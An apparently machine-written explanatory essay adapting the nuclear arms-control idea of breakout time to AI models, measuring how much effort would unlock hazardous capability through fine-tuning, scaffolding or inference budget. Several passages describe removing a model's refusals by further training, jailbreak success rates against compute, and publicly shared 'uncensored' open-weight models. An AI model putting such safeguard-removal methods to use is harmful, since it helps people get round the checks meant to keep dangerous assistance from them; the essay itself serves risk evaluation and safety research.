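# Breakout time: measuring how much effort unlocks hazardous capability in AI models

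## What breakout time means, in arms control and for an AI model

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. For an AI model, it can mean how long someone would need to get the model from its current capabilities to the point where its help is dangerous, for example in making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network.

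Developers and government institutes already test new models on hazardous tasks, or on safer tasks that need similar abilities. These tests mainly show what a model produces under test conditions. Suppose two models fail the same task. An engineer could get the first to pass in an afternoon by training it further on a few hundred well-chosen examples, while getting the second to pass would take a team of specialists a year. That difference matters to a company deciding whether to publish either model, but both get the same failing score.

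"Breakout time" is an established term for nuclear programmes. In writing on AI governance, it mostly refers to a state or laboratory breaking an agreement to limit AI development and racing to the forbidden level. Applying it to a single finished model extends the term, and researchers who run the relevant experiments rarely use it. They write instead about elicitation, tamper resistance or an adversary's budget.

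### The nuclear measure

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. To reach weapons grade, about 90 per cent, a country feeds uranium in gas form through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so the gas has to pass through many of them.

The endpoint for breakout time is a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, as defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. The figure allows for material lost in conversion and manufacturing.

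Engineers count the labour of enrichment in separative work units. If P kilograms of product, T kilograms of waste and F kilograms of feed contain the fractions p, t and f of uranium-235, the work is

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

For one significant quantity from natural uranium, this gives about 5,400 units if the waste is 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and about 4,700 if it is 0.4 per cent. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, used a fair middle value of 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

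In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in a deal with the United States and other powers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, and could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Heinonen put the output of one such machine at 0.75 to 1 unit a year. At the higher rate the sum is

5,000 units ÷ (5,060 machines × 1 unit a year) ≈ 1 year,

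and at the lower rate it comes to about 1.3 years. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended 1 unit a year as reasonable in the light of eight years of Iranian operation.

The permitted stock shortens the time. By the same formula, producing 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent takes 800 to 950 units of work, or about two months of output, so having it already leaves roughly ten to thirteen months. The official claim of at least a year falls inside that range, so whether it holds depends on the inputs. Heinonen, who wrote just before the deal and assumed the 6,500 machines then reported in the news, calculated about nine months starting from natural uranium. He said it was important to know which parameters Washington had used.

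The deal's text does not specify a one-year breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). Negotiators used the figure to decide how many centrifuges and how much uranium gas to allow. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official at the time, later explained that they wanted enough time for an international response. Heinonen likewise treats breakout time as detection time plus action time. He thought inspectors would notice open cheating within about two weeks, but if Iran hid the work, they would need at least two months to analyse environmental samples and another month to confirm the result, which would use up much of the buffer.

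Most of the work of enrichment comes early. By the formula, a country has done 63 or 64 per cent of the work once it has enough uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, about 90 per cent once it reaches 20 per cent enrichment, and 97 or 98 per cent once it reaches 60 per cent. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes with approval. This is why Iran's breakout time fell so fast after the deal collapsed. By May 2025 Iran had a stock at 60 per cent, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). State Department officials said that returning to the deal's limits would not have restored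 the full year, because Iranian engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges.

### What arms-control analysts object to

A country that wants a bomb will probably not make it in front of inspectors. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, reviewed the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had worked in secret, and none had tried to take declared material in view of inspectors. Acton calls this "sneak-out" and thinks negotiators should have made some concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for better access to hidden sites. The American government also judged secret facilities the likelier route, yet the one-year estimate covered only declared facilities. Corey Hinderstein, a former American official who worked on the deal, wrote that secret production would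 take longer than an open dash. Breakout time would then be a sort of minimum, though outsiders would not know when secret production had started.

The breakout calculation covers only the production of enriched uranium gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into metal, shaping the core, assembling the other components and fitting the result to a missile. Estimates for these steps vary a lot. American intelligence allowed about a year, some or all of which could run in parallel with enrichment. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. The IAEA estimates that converting nuclear material into finished metal components alone takes one to three weeks from pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, or three to twelve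 months from low-enriched uranium. Those figures assume that the necessary plants exist, that the country has rehearsed the processes and that the rest of the device is built and tested.

One bomb is also an odd goal, because testing it would use it up and not testing it would leave the government relying on an untried design. The Foreign Policy Research Institute therefore separates "nominal" breakout time, the simple calculation, from "effective" breakout time, which runs until the country can be reasonably certain of having a usable weapon. In the Institute's view, even three bombs' worth of material might not be enough for Iran to reach that certainty, given its record of getting things wrong at first.

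Analysts also disagreed about how fast a country would really go. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary during the negotiations, described breakout time as the time to the first bomb's worth of material "in an all-out effort". The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that such calculations assume perfect performance, which is unlikely even without sabotage. That assumption makes the estimate too short. The Foreign Policy Research Institute worried that the estimate was too long, because Iran would keep thousands of disconnected centrifuges in storage and North Korea had once reversed similar "disablement" measures faster than expected. Brookings replied that Iran had installed only about 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, so it could hardly bring 13,000 back into service within a few months, and certainly not unnoticed. The disagreement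 was about skilled labour and preparation, on which there was little evidence.

The 25 kg figure is also disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium to about one eighth. That would shorten the one-year estimate to about six weeks. Brookings accepted that outside experts think a smaller bomb is possible, but doubted that a country that had risked war to build its first bomb would skimp on the material.

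Breakout time measures capacity, not intent. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six, but the State Department still saw no decision to build a weapon. A reliable calculation also requires a known starting stock, which nobody now has for Iran. Inspectors have had no access to the country's main enrichment sites since the strikes of June 2025, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that they cannot verify the state or whereabouts of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium.

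Officials kept the measure despite all this because it let them compare one set of limits with another. A State Department official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. The calculation seems to work well for ranking proposals under the same assumptions, though it is a poor forecast of when a country will have a bomb.

### How developers build a model, and how others can change it

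A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the function produces for a given input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them has the model.

The developer sets the weights by training the model in two broad stages. In pre-training, a program adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model gets nearly all of its general knowledge from pre-training, including whatever the text contained about chemistry, viruses or computer security. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on graded attempts at tasks, until it follows instructions, reasons at some length and uses tools such as a web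 browser. Companies have been spending more and more on post-training.

Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It changes how the model responds but does not necessarily remove what the model learned before. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may or may not have the knowledge to answer it, and a test that counts only correct answers gives the same score in both cases.

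Fine-tuning, scaffolding and a larger inference budget can each get more out of a finished model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of data or tasks, which alters its weights. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training cost. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work, without changing the weights. The inference budget is the amount of computing, usually counted in tokens, that the model may use on an answer. A model that fails a programming problem in one short attempt will sometimes solve it when a scaffold lets it try a hundred times and checks each attempt against a test.

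The way a developer releases a model determines which of these ways are available. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can log those requests, block a customer, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and alter them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

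Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task. It can be as simple as wording a question better, or it can combine fine-tuning, scaffolding and a large inference budget. Every test result involves some elicitation, often a modest amount, and the engineer with a free afternoon in the example above does more of it than the testers did.

### How far the comparison carries

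Some proposals for an AI treaty already apply breakout time to states, using it to set limits as the Iran deal did. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list among their open research questions how long an actor would need to produce its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of model capability, given different starting points. They mostly have countries and large AI projects in mind. For a single model that already exists, breakout time depends much less on chips and factories and a great deal on what the weights contain.

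The idea of stored work fits AI models fairly well. Pre-training is roughly like the first stage of uranium enrichment: it is the long, expensive part, and somebody has already paid for it. A group that could never afford to train a large model can download one, and may then need only the last, cheap part of the work to reach a dangerous result.

No formula gives the work remaining before an AI model reaches a hazardous capability, as one does for enriching uranium to weapons grade. For uranium, a technician measures the share of uranium-235 in a gas sample and calculates the remaining work from that. Even then, the percentage can mislead a layperson, because most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is already done at 20 per cent. A model that scores 20 per cent on a hazardous task might be held back by refusals and clumsiness with tools, in which case a day of fine-tuning could be enough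 to unlock the capability. It might instead lack the knowledge, and teaching it would require data that may be hard to get.

The largest difference is that a country has to enrich another 25 kg for each further bomb, while someone who has altered a model can copy the file for the price of the storage and give it to anybody. The objection that no sensible government would break out for a single bomb therefore doesn't apply to AI, because one success is enough. The breakout time that matters is that of the fastest group willing to share its result.

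Enrichment also rests on known physics, so the amount of work per bomb stays the same. Centrifuges do improve. Heinonen rated a later Iranian model at 5 units a year, against 1 for the first generation, and cited estimates of ten to twenty times the first generation's efficiency for machines still in development. But a country has to build the better machines before it gains anything from them. In AI, a new method can reduce the work itself by needing fewer examples or less computing for the same effect, and once its inventors publish it, everyone else can use it within days. An estimate made this year may be far too long by next year, even though the model has not changed.

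The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of a year to leave time for detection and response. How much a longer breakout time helps in this way for an AI model depends on how the model is released. The company behind a closed model can watch for suspicious use and cut it off, so a longer breakout time gives it more time to act. With an open-weight model, inspectors have no inventory to check and no authority can recall the copies, so every breakout would be a sneak-out in Acton's sense. An estimate made before release can still inform the decision to publish. After release, it mainly helps the people preparing defences judge how long they have.

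Several of the nuclear objections apply to models with little change. Someone using a model that passes a test on planning an attack still needs materials, money and competence to carry one out, much as a country with 28 kg of enriched uranium still needs to build a weapon. Intent is, if anything, harder to judge, because the possible users of a downloaded model are unknown and very numerous. A breakout figure also means little without its assumptions. The IAEA publishes its conversion times with a list of what the country is assumed to have ready. A figure for a model should likewise state who does the work, with what tools and data, and from which version of the weights they start.

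## What exactly is being measured

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's danger threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if, with the model's help, a malicious person as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure after three months of work and a million dollars spent on computers.

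This is already most of a definition. It specifies an actor, a task, a budget and a chance of success, although "substantial" could mean 10 per cent or 60. It leaves out the model version and the date, which both matter a good deal.

### The parts of the definition

An estimate of unlocking effort needs six inputs. The letters are a private shorthand, since the field has no agreed notation:

- M, the starting model, down to the exact version of the weights
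- T, the task
- h, the hazard threshold, which is a score on that task
- A, the actor, with a stated skill, equipment and kind of access to the model
- d, the date, which settles what methods are available
- q, the chance of success that counts as enough

The unlocking effort U is the least effort that gives an actor A a chance q of bringing a model M to a score of h on a test T, using the methods available at date d. Breakout time is the calendar time A needs to bring M to that score.

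Researchers already describe very different actors. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes someone with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can query a company's model repeatedly over the internet. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a much stronger actor when they tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. This actor has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, and can collect data in the hazardous field, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. We can infer almost nothing about one of these actors from a figure measured for the other.

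Testers can rarely run the hazardous task itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, splits a capability test into four steps: choosing a measure of the risk, building a safer proxy task, getting the best possible performance on the proxy, and extrapolating back to the risk. An estimate of unlocking effort based on a proxy depends on that extrapolation, and will be too low if the proxy is easier than the real task.

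Companies also define the threshold differently. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI bases its cyber threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its own on how much additional harm is expected. The same capability can therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but stay below Google DeepMind's, in which case the effort needed to unlock the same model depends on which threshold is used.

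The date matters because methods improve while the weights stay the same. Redwood Research thinks testers can stand in for a specific actor at a specific time. In its example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists they represent. But a developer probably can't assemble a group that could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

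### Why the result is a curve

Teams with the same skill and budget won't all need the same amount of effort to succeed. One might find the right approach in a week, while another wastes a month on bad data. Suppose many equally able teams try to bring the same model to the threshold. S(e) is the share of those attempts that have not succeeded by effort e. It starts at 1 and falls as effort grows. The unlocking effort for a required chance of success q is the smallest e at which S(e) ≤ 1 − q.

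The idea comes from computer security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) adapts it from reliability engineering, where the basic quantity is the probability that a machine runs for a given time without failing. For deliberate attacks, the paper replaces time with the attacker's effort, because a weak system can run for years if nobody attacks it. It defines R(e) = P(E > e), where E is the effort needed for the next breach. S(e) is the same function applied to a model.

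In the simplest case, every try has the same small chance of success, whatever came before. If that chance is 1 per cent, the probability that all n tries fail is S(n) = 0.99ⁿ. It then takes 69 tries to have an even chance of at least one success, 230 for a 90 per cent chance and 459 for 99 per cent.

Littlewood and colleagues weren't sure that attackers behave like this. People tend to try their most promising ideas first, so further effort should be less and less likely to succeed. But they also learn from their failures, which should make later attempts more likely to succeed. The curve might also never reach zero, because some attackers would fail even with unlimited resources. If half of all teams succeed within a day and the other half never do, the unlocking effort for a 50 per cent chance is one day, but no finite effort gives a 90 per cent chance.

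The most important part of the curve depends on how many people are trying. If a hundred groups work independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of success at some level of effort, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Many groups can work on an open-weight model, so the part of the curve where the chance of success is only a few per cent may matter more than the middle. Real groups read the same papers and would often fail for the same reasons, so 63 per cent is probably too high.

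Wallace and colleagues drew a related curve for gpt-oss on professional-level problems from hacking competitions. It plots the share of problems solved, rather than the share of teams that succeed, against the number of tries. They extended the curve beyond their data and estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75 per cent of the problems. They thought a well-resourced group could make that many tries while searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

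Unlocking effort is the effort required by the easiest method available, so testing only one method can mislead. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plotted the share of successful attempts to get past a model's refusals against the computing spent, using three methods and at most ten requests. It compared the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training made the model easier to break with the method that used the most computing, but harder to break with the other two. An attacker free to choose would use the method that needed the least computing. For that method, the extra training raised the computing needed for a 50 per cent chance of success from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, or about 16 per cent. Another model judged which attempts had succeeded, and the answers it judged harmful were not necessarily useful.

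### Effort comes in several currencies

*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists the likely components of an attacker's effort: education, skill, experience, computer time, time online and working hours. Someone altering a model also needs training data and money. These do not convert into one another at a fixed rate.

Some measures of effort are fairly easy to convert into others. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations because they can be converted into machine-hours, energy or dollars, given the hardware and the rental contract. Skilled labour and data are harder to convert. A million dollars can quickly buy a great deal of computing, but it may not buy a specialist's help or data that nobody has collected. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

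Resources can also replace each other up to a point. One team might reach the threshold with 2,000 machine-hours and 40 hours of expert work, and another with 200 machine-hours and 400 hours of expert work. Which is the "least effort" depends on which resource the actor is short of. An estimate in dollars therefore has to include the prices used, and an estimate in machine-hours has to include the hours of expert work. Some researchers avoid prices by measuring how much information the model lacks, in bits.

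Certifiers of secure products combine different kinds of effort by giving each one points. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, compares two of the official tables. In the general table, more than six months of work can earn 19 points, and a team of several experts can earn 8. In the smartcard table, more than four months spent finding an attack earns 6 points, and a team of several experts earns 7. So time counts for more than twice as much as expertise in the general table, but slightly less than expertise in the smartcard table. The points are useful for comparing two products under the same table, but the relative weights given to different kinds of effort are a convention.

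Calendar time depends on how much of the work can go on side by side. A thousand one-hour tries take six weeks on one machine and one hour on a thousand machines, for the same total effort. Ten experiments of three days each, where each depends on the result of the last, take a month however rich the actor is. As a rough formula,

t = s + w/n,

where s is the time for the steps that have to follow one another, w is the work that people or machines can share, and n is how many of them share it. Once a uranium plant is running, most of its work is of the kind that machines can share, which is why negotiators could lengthen Iran's breakout time by limiting centrifuges. With a model, more money shrinks w/n and does nothing for s.

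For a similar reason, Littlewood and colleagues separated how well a system withstands a given effort from how quickly attackers spend that effort. The first is mostly a property of the system, but the speed depends on the attackers and is much harder to find out. A laboratory can therefore measure unlocking effort more directly than breakout time, which also requires an assumption about the actor's staff and machines.

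### Three models that score zero

A model can fail a hazardous task because of refusal, lack of practice or lack of knowledge. A model that refuses is able to do the task but declines. A model that lacks practice has the relevant facts in its weights but can't apply them, because it mishandles tools, loses track of a long job or stops too early. A model that lacks knowledge never learned the facts.

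In a thought experiment with fictitious numbers, three models score 0 out of 100 on the same task, and the hazard threshold is 60. The actor is a group of competent engineers who can hire specialists. They pay $100 for each hour of skilled work and want a 50% chance of success.

| Model | Skilled hours | Computing | Total cost | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 4 | $50 | $450 | half a day |
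| Lacks practice | 400 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 10 weeks |
| Lacks knowledge | 40,000 | $4 million | $8 million | 20 years |

The refusing model needs only a little further training. For the model that lacks practice, engineers have to build exercises, find a way to grade them and train the model over many attempts. For the model that lacks knowledge, specialists first have to collect or write the missing material, which accounts for most of the hours. This model costs nearly 18,000 times as much to unlock as the refusing one. If the work divides neatly, twenty people could do the 40,000 hours in a year. That would cut the breakout time to a twentieth of what one person would need, but the unlocking effort would stay the same.

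The gpt-oss tests produced two scores of 0 for different reasons. On long written questions about biological threats, the model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it scored above the approximate expert level of 20 per cent. In five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a chain of attack steps, it also scored 0 unless the testers gave hints. It had not refused these tasks, and it still scored 0 after training on 264 problems from hacking competitions. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon.

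The second case suggests that the order of effort in the table is not a fixed rule. Those failures looked like a lack of practice, yet practice on related problems hardly helped. A lack of knowledge, however, can be easy to fix when the user can give the model the missing document. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends removing hazardous material from the training data, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It adds that this does not stop a model from using such material when it arrives through a search tool. Someone who has the material could also try to teach it to the model.

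A model can have all three barriers at once. If training removes its refusals, the other two remain, so its score may stay at zero even though it is closer to the threshold.

### How other measures differ

Unlocking effort is the effort it would take to get a particular test score from a model, whereas the test score measures how well the model performs with whatever effort the testers made.

The refusal rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model declines. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal shows only that one answer was safe, and does not show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a single test will almost always record a refusal, but someone who asks three thousand times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The refusal rate also describes the model as released, which anyone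 who holds the weights can change.

Some developers report the gap between a model's default score and the best score they could elicit. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating one such gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. This gap comes closer to measuring unlocking effort, since it shows that there is something to unlock. But it is still measured in test points, and a 40-point gap might take an afternoon or a year to open.

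Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Both studies measured what people did with the models as they were. A model could be easy to unlock and still give little uplift, for instance if its answers are already in textbooks or if the user's main difficulty is the laboratory work.

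METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. This is easy to confuse with unlocking effort, which can also be given in hours but counts the time an actor spends working on the model. CSIS cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Newer models therefore start closer to a given cyber threshold, but the finding doesn't show how much work would bring last year's model to the same point.

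### Ladders and gates

Of these measures, only uplift involves a particular group of people. CSIS puts the actor at the centre, using the metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Every actor starts partway up. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few.

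A model can provide some of what a person lacks, such as information, code, plans and troubleshooting help. It can explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or uranium. The same model may therefore leave a novice far short of a hazardous capability but enable a trained expert to reach it.

The ladder is an illustration rather than a measurement, because its rungs vary in size and two spare rungs in one place may not make up for a missing one elsewhere. It does help to separate two distances that are easily confused. The unlocking effort is the distance from the model as the actor finds it to the hazard threshold. The other distance runs from a model at the threshold to actual harm. An engineer without a laboratory might alter a model in a day and then be unable to do anything with it. A biologist with a laboratory and no programming skill might never manage the alteration,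 but could use the altered model at once if someone else supplied it.

### Copiers, ready-made models and experts

Actors can often use someone else's work, so the effort required of the first actor and of those who follow should be measured separately. Smartcard certifiers already make this distinction. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives separate scores to "identification", the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation", the work of repeating it on another card from written instructions. It assumes that the discoverer shares everything, but notes that rival criminal groups might not.

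A special rule applies when the discoverer extracts a master key common to all the cards. Exploitation then earns no points, because the instructions already contain the key. An altered model file, which anyone can copy, is much like that master key. Publishing only the method saves the next team less, because that team still has to pay for its own training run.

ENISA adds the two scores together, reasoning that both belong to the complete attack. For models, keeping them separate seems better. The model in the table that lacks knowledge costs the first actor $8 million, while a copier pays only for a download and a machine to run it on. If a thousand people copy it, the average cost is about $8,000 each, but nobody paid that amount. The first actor's cost affects whether and when a dangerous version will exist, and the copier's cost affects how many people can use it soon afterwards.

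Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who don't modify the weights, skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. They consider the interaction between these actors more important than any one of them, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already publicly available.

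The definition can handle this if M is the best version the actor can get on date d, rather than the version the developer released. An ordinary user's unlocking effort may then fall sharply overnight, even though the original file has not changed. It doesn't reach zero, because running the largest models takes substantial computing power and some expertise. An "uncensored" version may also have had only its refusals removed, in which case it still lacks any practice or knowledge that the original lacked.

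Low unlocking effort can be misleading when the actor is already very capable. A leading biology laboratory could perhaps bring a model to the threshold with little effort by training it on the laboratory's own notes, but the laboratory would have learned nothing new from the model. For such an actor, it is useful to compare the unlocking effort with the least effort needed to get the same result without this model. Wallace and colleagues gave this kind of comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, and found that on most of their biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

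The comparison has a weakness, which they also point out. Several releases can each add very little to what is already available but together bring open models to a dangerous level. If the baseline always includes the latest release, the next one will look nearly harmless. Keeping the baseline fixed at an earlier date would show how the small increases add up.

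## Measuring the missing information in bits, examples and parameters

One way to measure how far a model is from a given score is to count the smallest amount of information that someone has to add for the model to reach it. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the model must already have held nearly everything the task needs, whereas a lot was missing if it takes gigabytes. The count doesn't depend on wages or computing prices, so it avoids conversions between different kinds of effort.

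The simplest unit is the training example. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pre-trained model good at following instructions. But examples can range from a single word to ten pages, and one that the model would have answered correctly anyway adds almost no information. Bits and trained parameters are finer units, though each has its own problems.

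### Loss as the length of a message

Training software records the model's loss on each example, which measures how badly the model predicted the correct answer. If the model gave that answer a probability p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1,024.

The same number is also the length of a message in an efficient code, which gives likely messages shorter strings than unlikely ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the best code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. A model that predicts answers well can therefore compress them well.

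Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) used this to measure what fine-tuning puts into a model in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model and identical training software. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, so that a likely answer takes few bits. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it in the same way. The two copies still match and are now slightly better at the task, so the second answer usually takes fewer bits than it would have at the start. Alice and Bob repeat this for the rest of the list.

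This procedure is called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Bob ends up with the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on each example, measured just before it trained on that example.

Some of what Alice sends does not improve the model. Answers can stay partly unpredictable however much training the model gets, and Alice has to pay for that part every time. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts it:

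EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Suppose there are four examples, with losses of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 bits. The model gives the first correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and the last one 84 per cent. After training, its average loss on new examples is 0.1 bits. Alice sent a total of 2.0 bits. Sending four new answers with the trained model would take 0.4 bits, so training put 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 bits of reusable information into the weights. A laboratory can calculate this from its ordinary training records and one test.

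Coin flips show why the subtraction matters. If the "correct" answers are random, each one takes 1 bit to encode at the start and still takes 1 bit at the end, so a hundred of them give 100 − 100 = 0 bits. This holds even if the model has memorised all hundred answers, because memorising them doesn't help it predict the next flip.

Donoway and colleagues proved that EDL is never negative on average if the examples come independently from one source and no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Under these conditions, each term of the sum compares an earlier model with a final model that is, on average, at least as good. The second condition fails if the adjustments are too large or if training continues until the model memorises its examples and gets worse at everything else. A negative average means that training damaged the model, but a single measurement can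 also fall slightly below zero by chance.

The EDL figure depends on the training method as well as the model. A program that makes smaller adjustments might give losses of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 bits on the same four examples, a total of 3.4 bits. Only the first encounter with each example counts toward this total, but training usually goes over the data several times, so later passes could still bring the final loss down to 0.1 bits per example. The result would then be 3.4 − 0.4 = 3.0 bits, nearly twice as much for the same data and an equally good model. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence because training methods differ in efficiency, but two EDL figures are comparable only if the same method produced both.

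### How elicitation and teaching differ

Fine-tuning mostly has to bring out an existing ability when a model is held back by refusals, but it has to teach a new one when the model lacks knowledge. Either process can raise the model's score from zero to the same level. Donoway and colleagues argue that the flow of information during training can show which happened, and they use toy models to explain why.

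In elicitation, a model might be able to answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", but have no information about which one the questioner wants. If there are eight such styles of answer, all equally likely, the first example provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is enough to identify the right style. Later examples add no bits, so the total stays at 3 and the average per example falls.

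For teaching, take a task that consists of 100 separate facts. Each example covers one fact at random, and the model handles a fact well only after seeing it once. Early examples improve the model very little, because a new question will probably be about a fact it hasn't met. As coverage grows, each example adds more reusable information, until most examples are repeats and the average falls again. If K is the number of facts and knowing one saves Δ bits on questions about it, then

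EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)],

and the average per example peaks when n is about 1.79 times K. With 100 facts and a saving of 1 bit for each, the two cases compare like this:

| Examples | Elicitation, total bits | Per example | Teaching, total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.017 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.10 |

After ten examples, the model that is learning new facts has absorbed fewer bits than the other model, but it still lacks about 90 of the 100 facts. So a small EDL indicates latent capability only if the model's score has risen a lot. If the score is low, a small EDL may just mean that training has hardly begun or that there was nothing to learn.

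The answer format can distort the measurement. A model that has to write "The answer is X" learns the phrase within a few examples, which adds to the measured information early in training but is unrelated to the ability being tested. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself.

Real models appear to behave much like the toy ones. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues' summary of these experiments says that EDL per token fell steadily with more data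 when eliciting an ability, but rose at first when teaching one. The pattern held for Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

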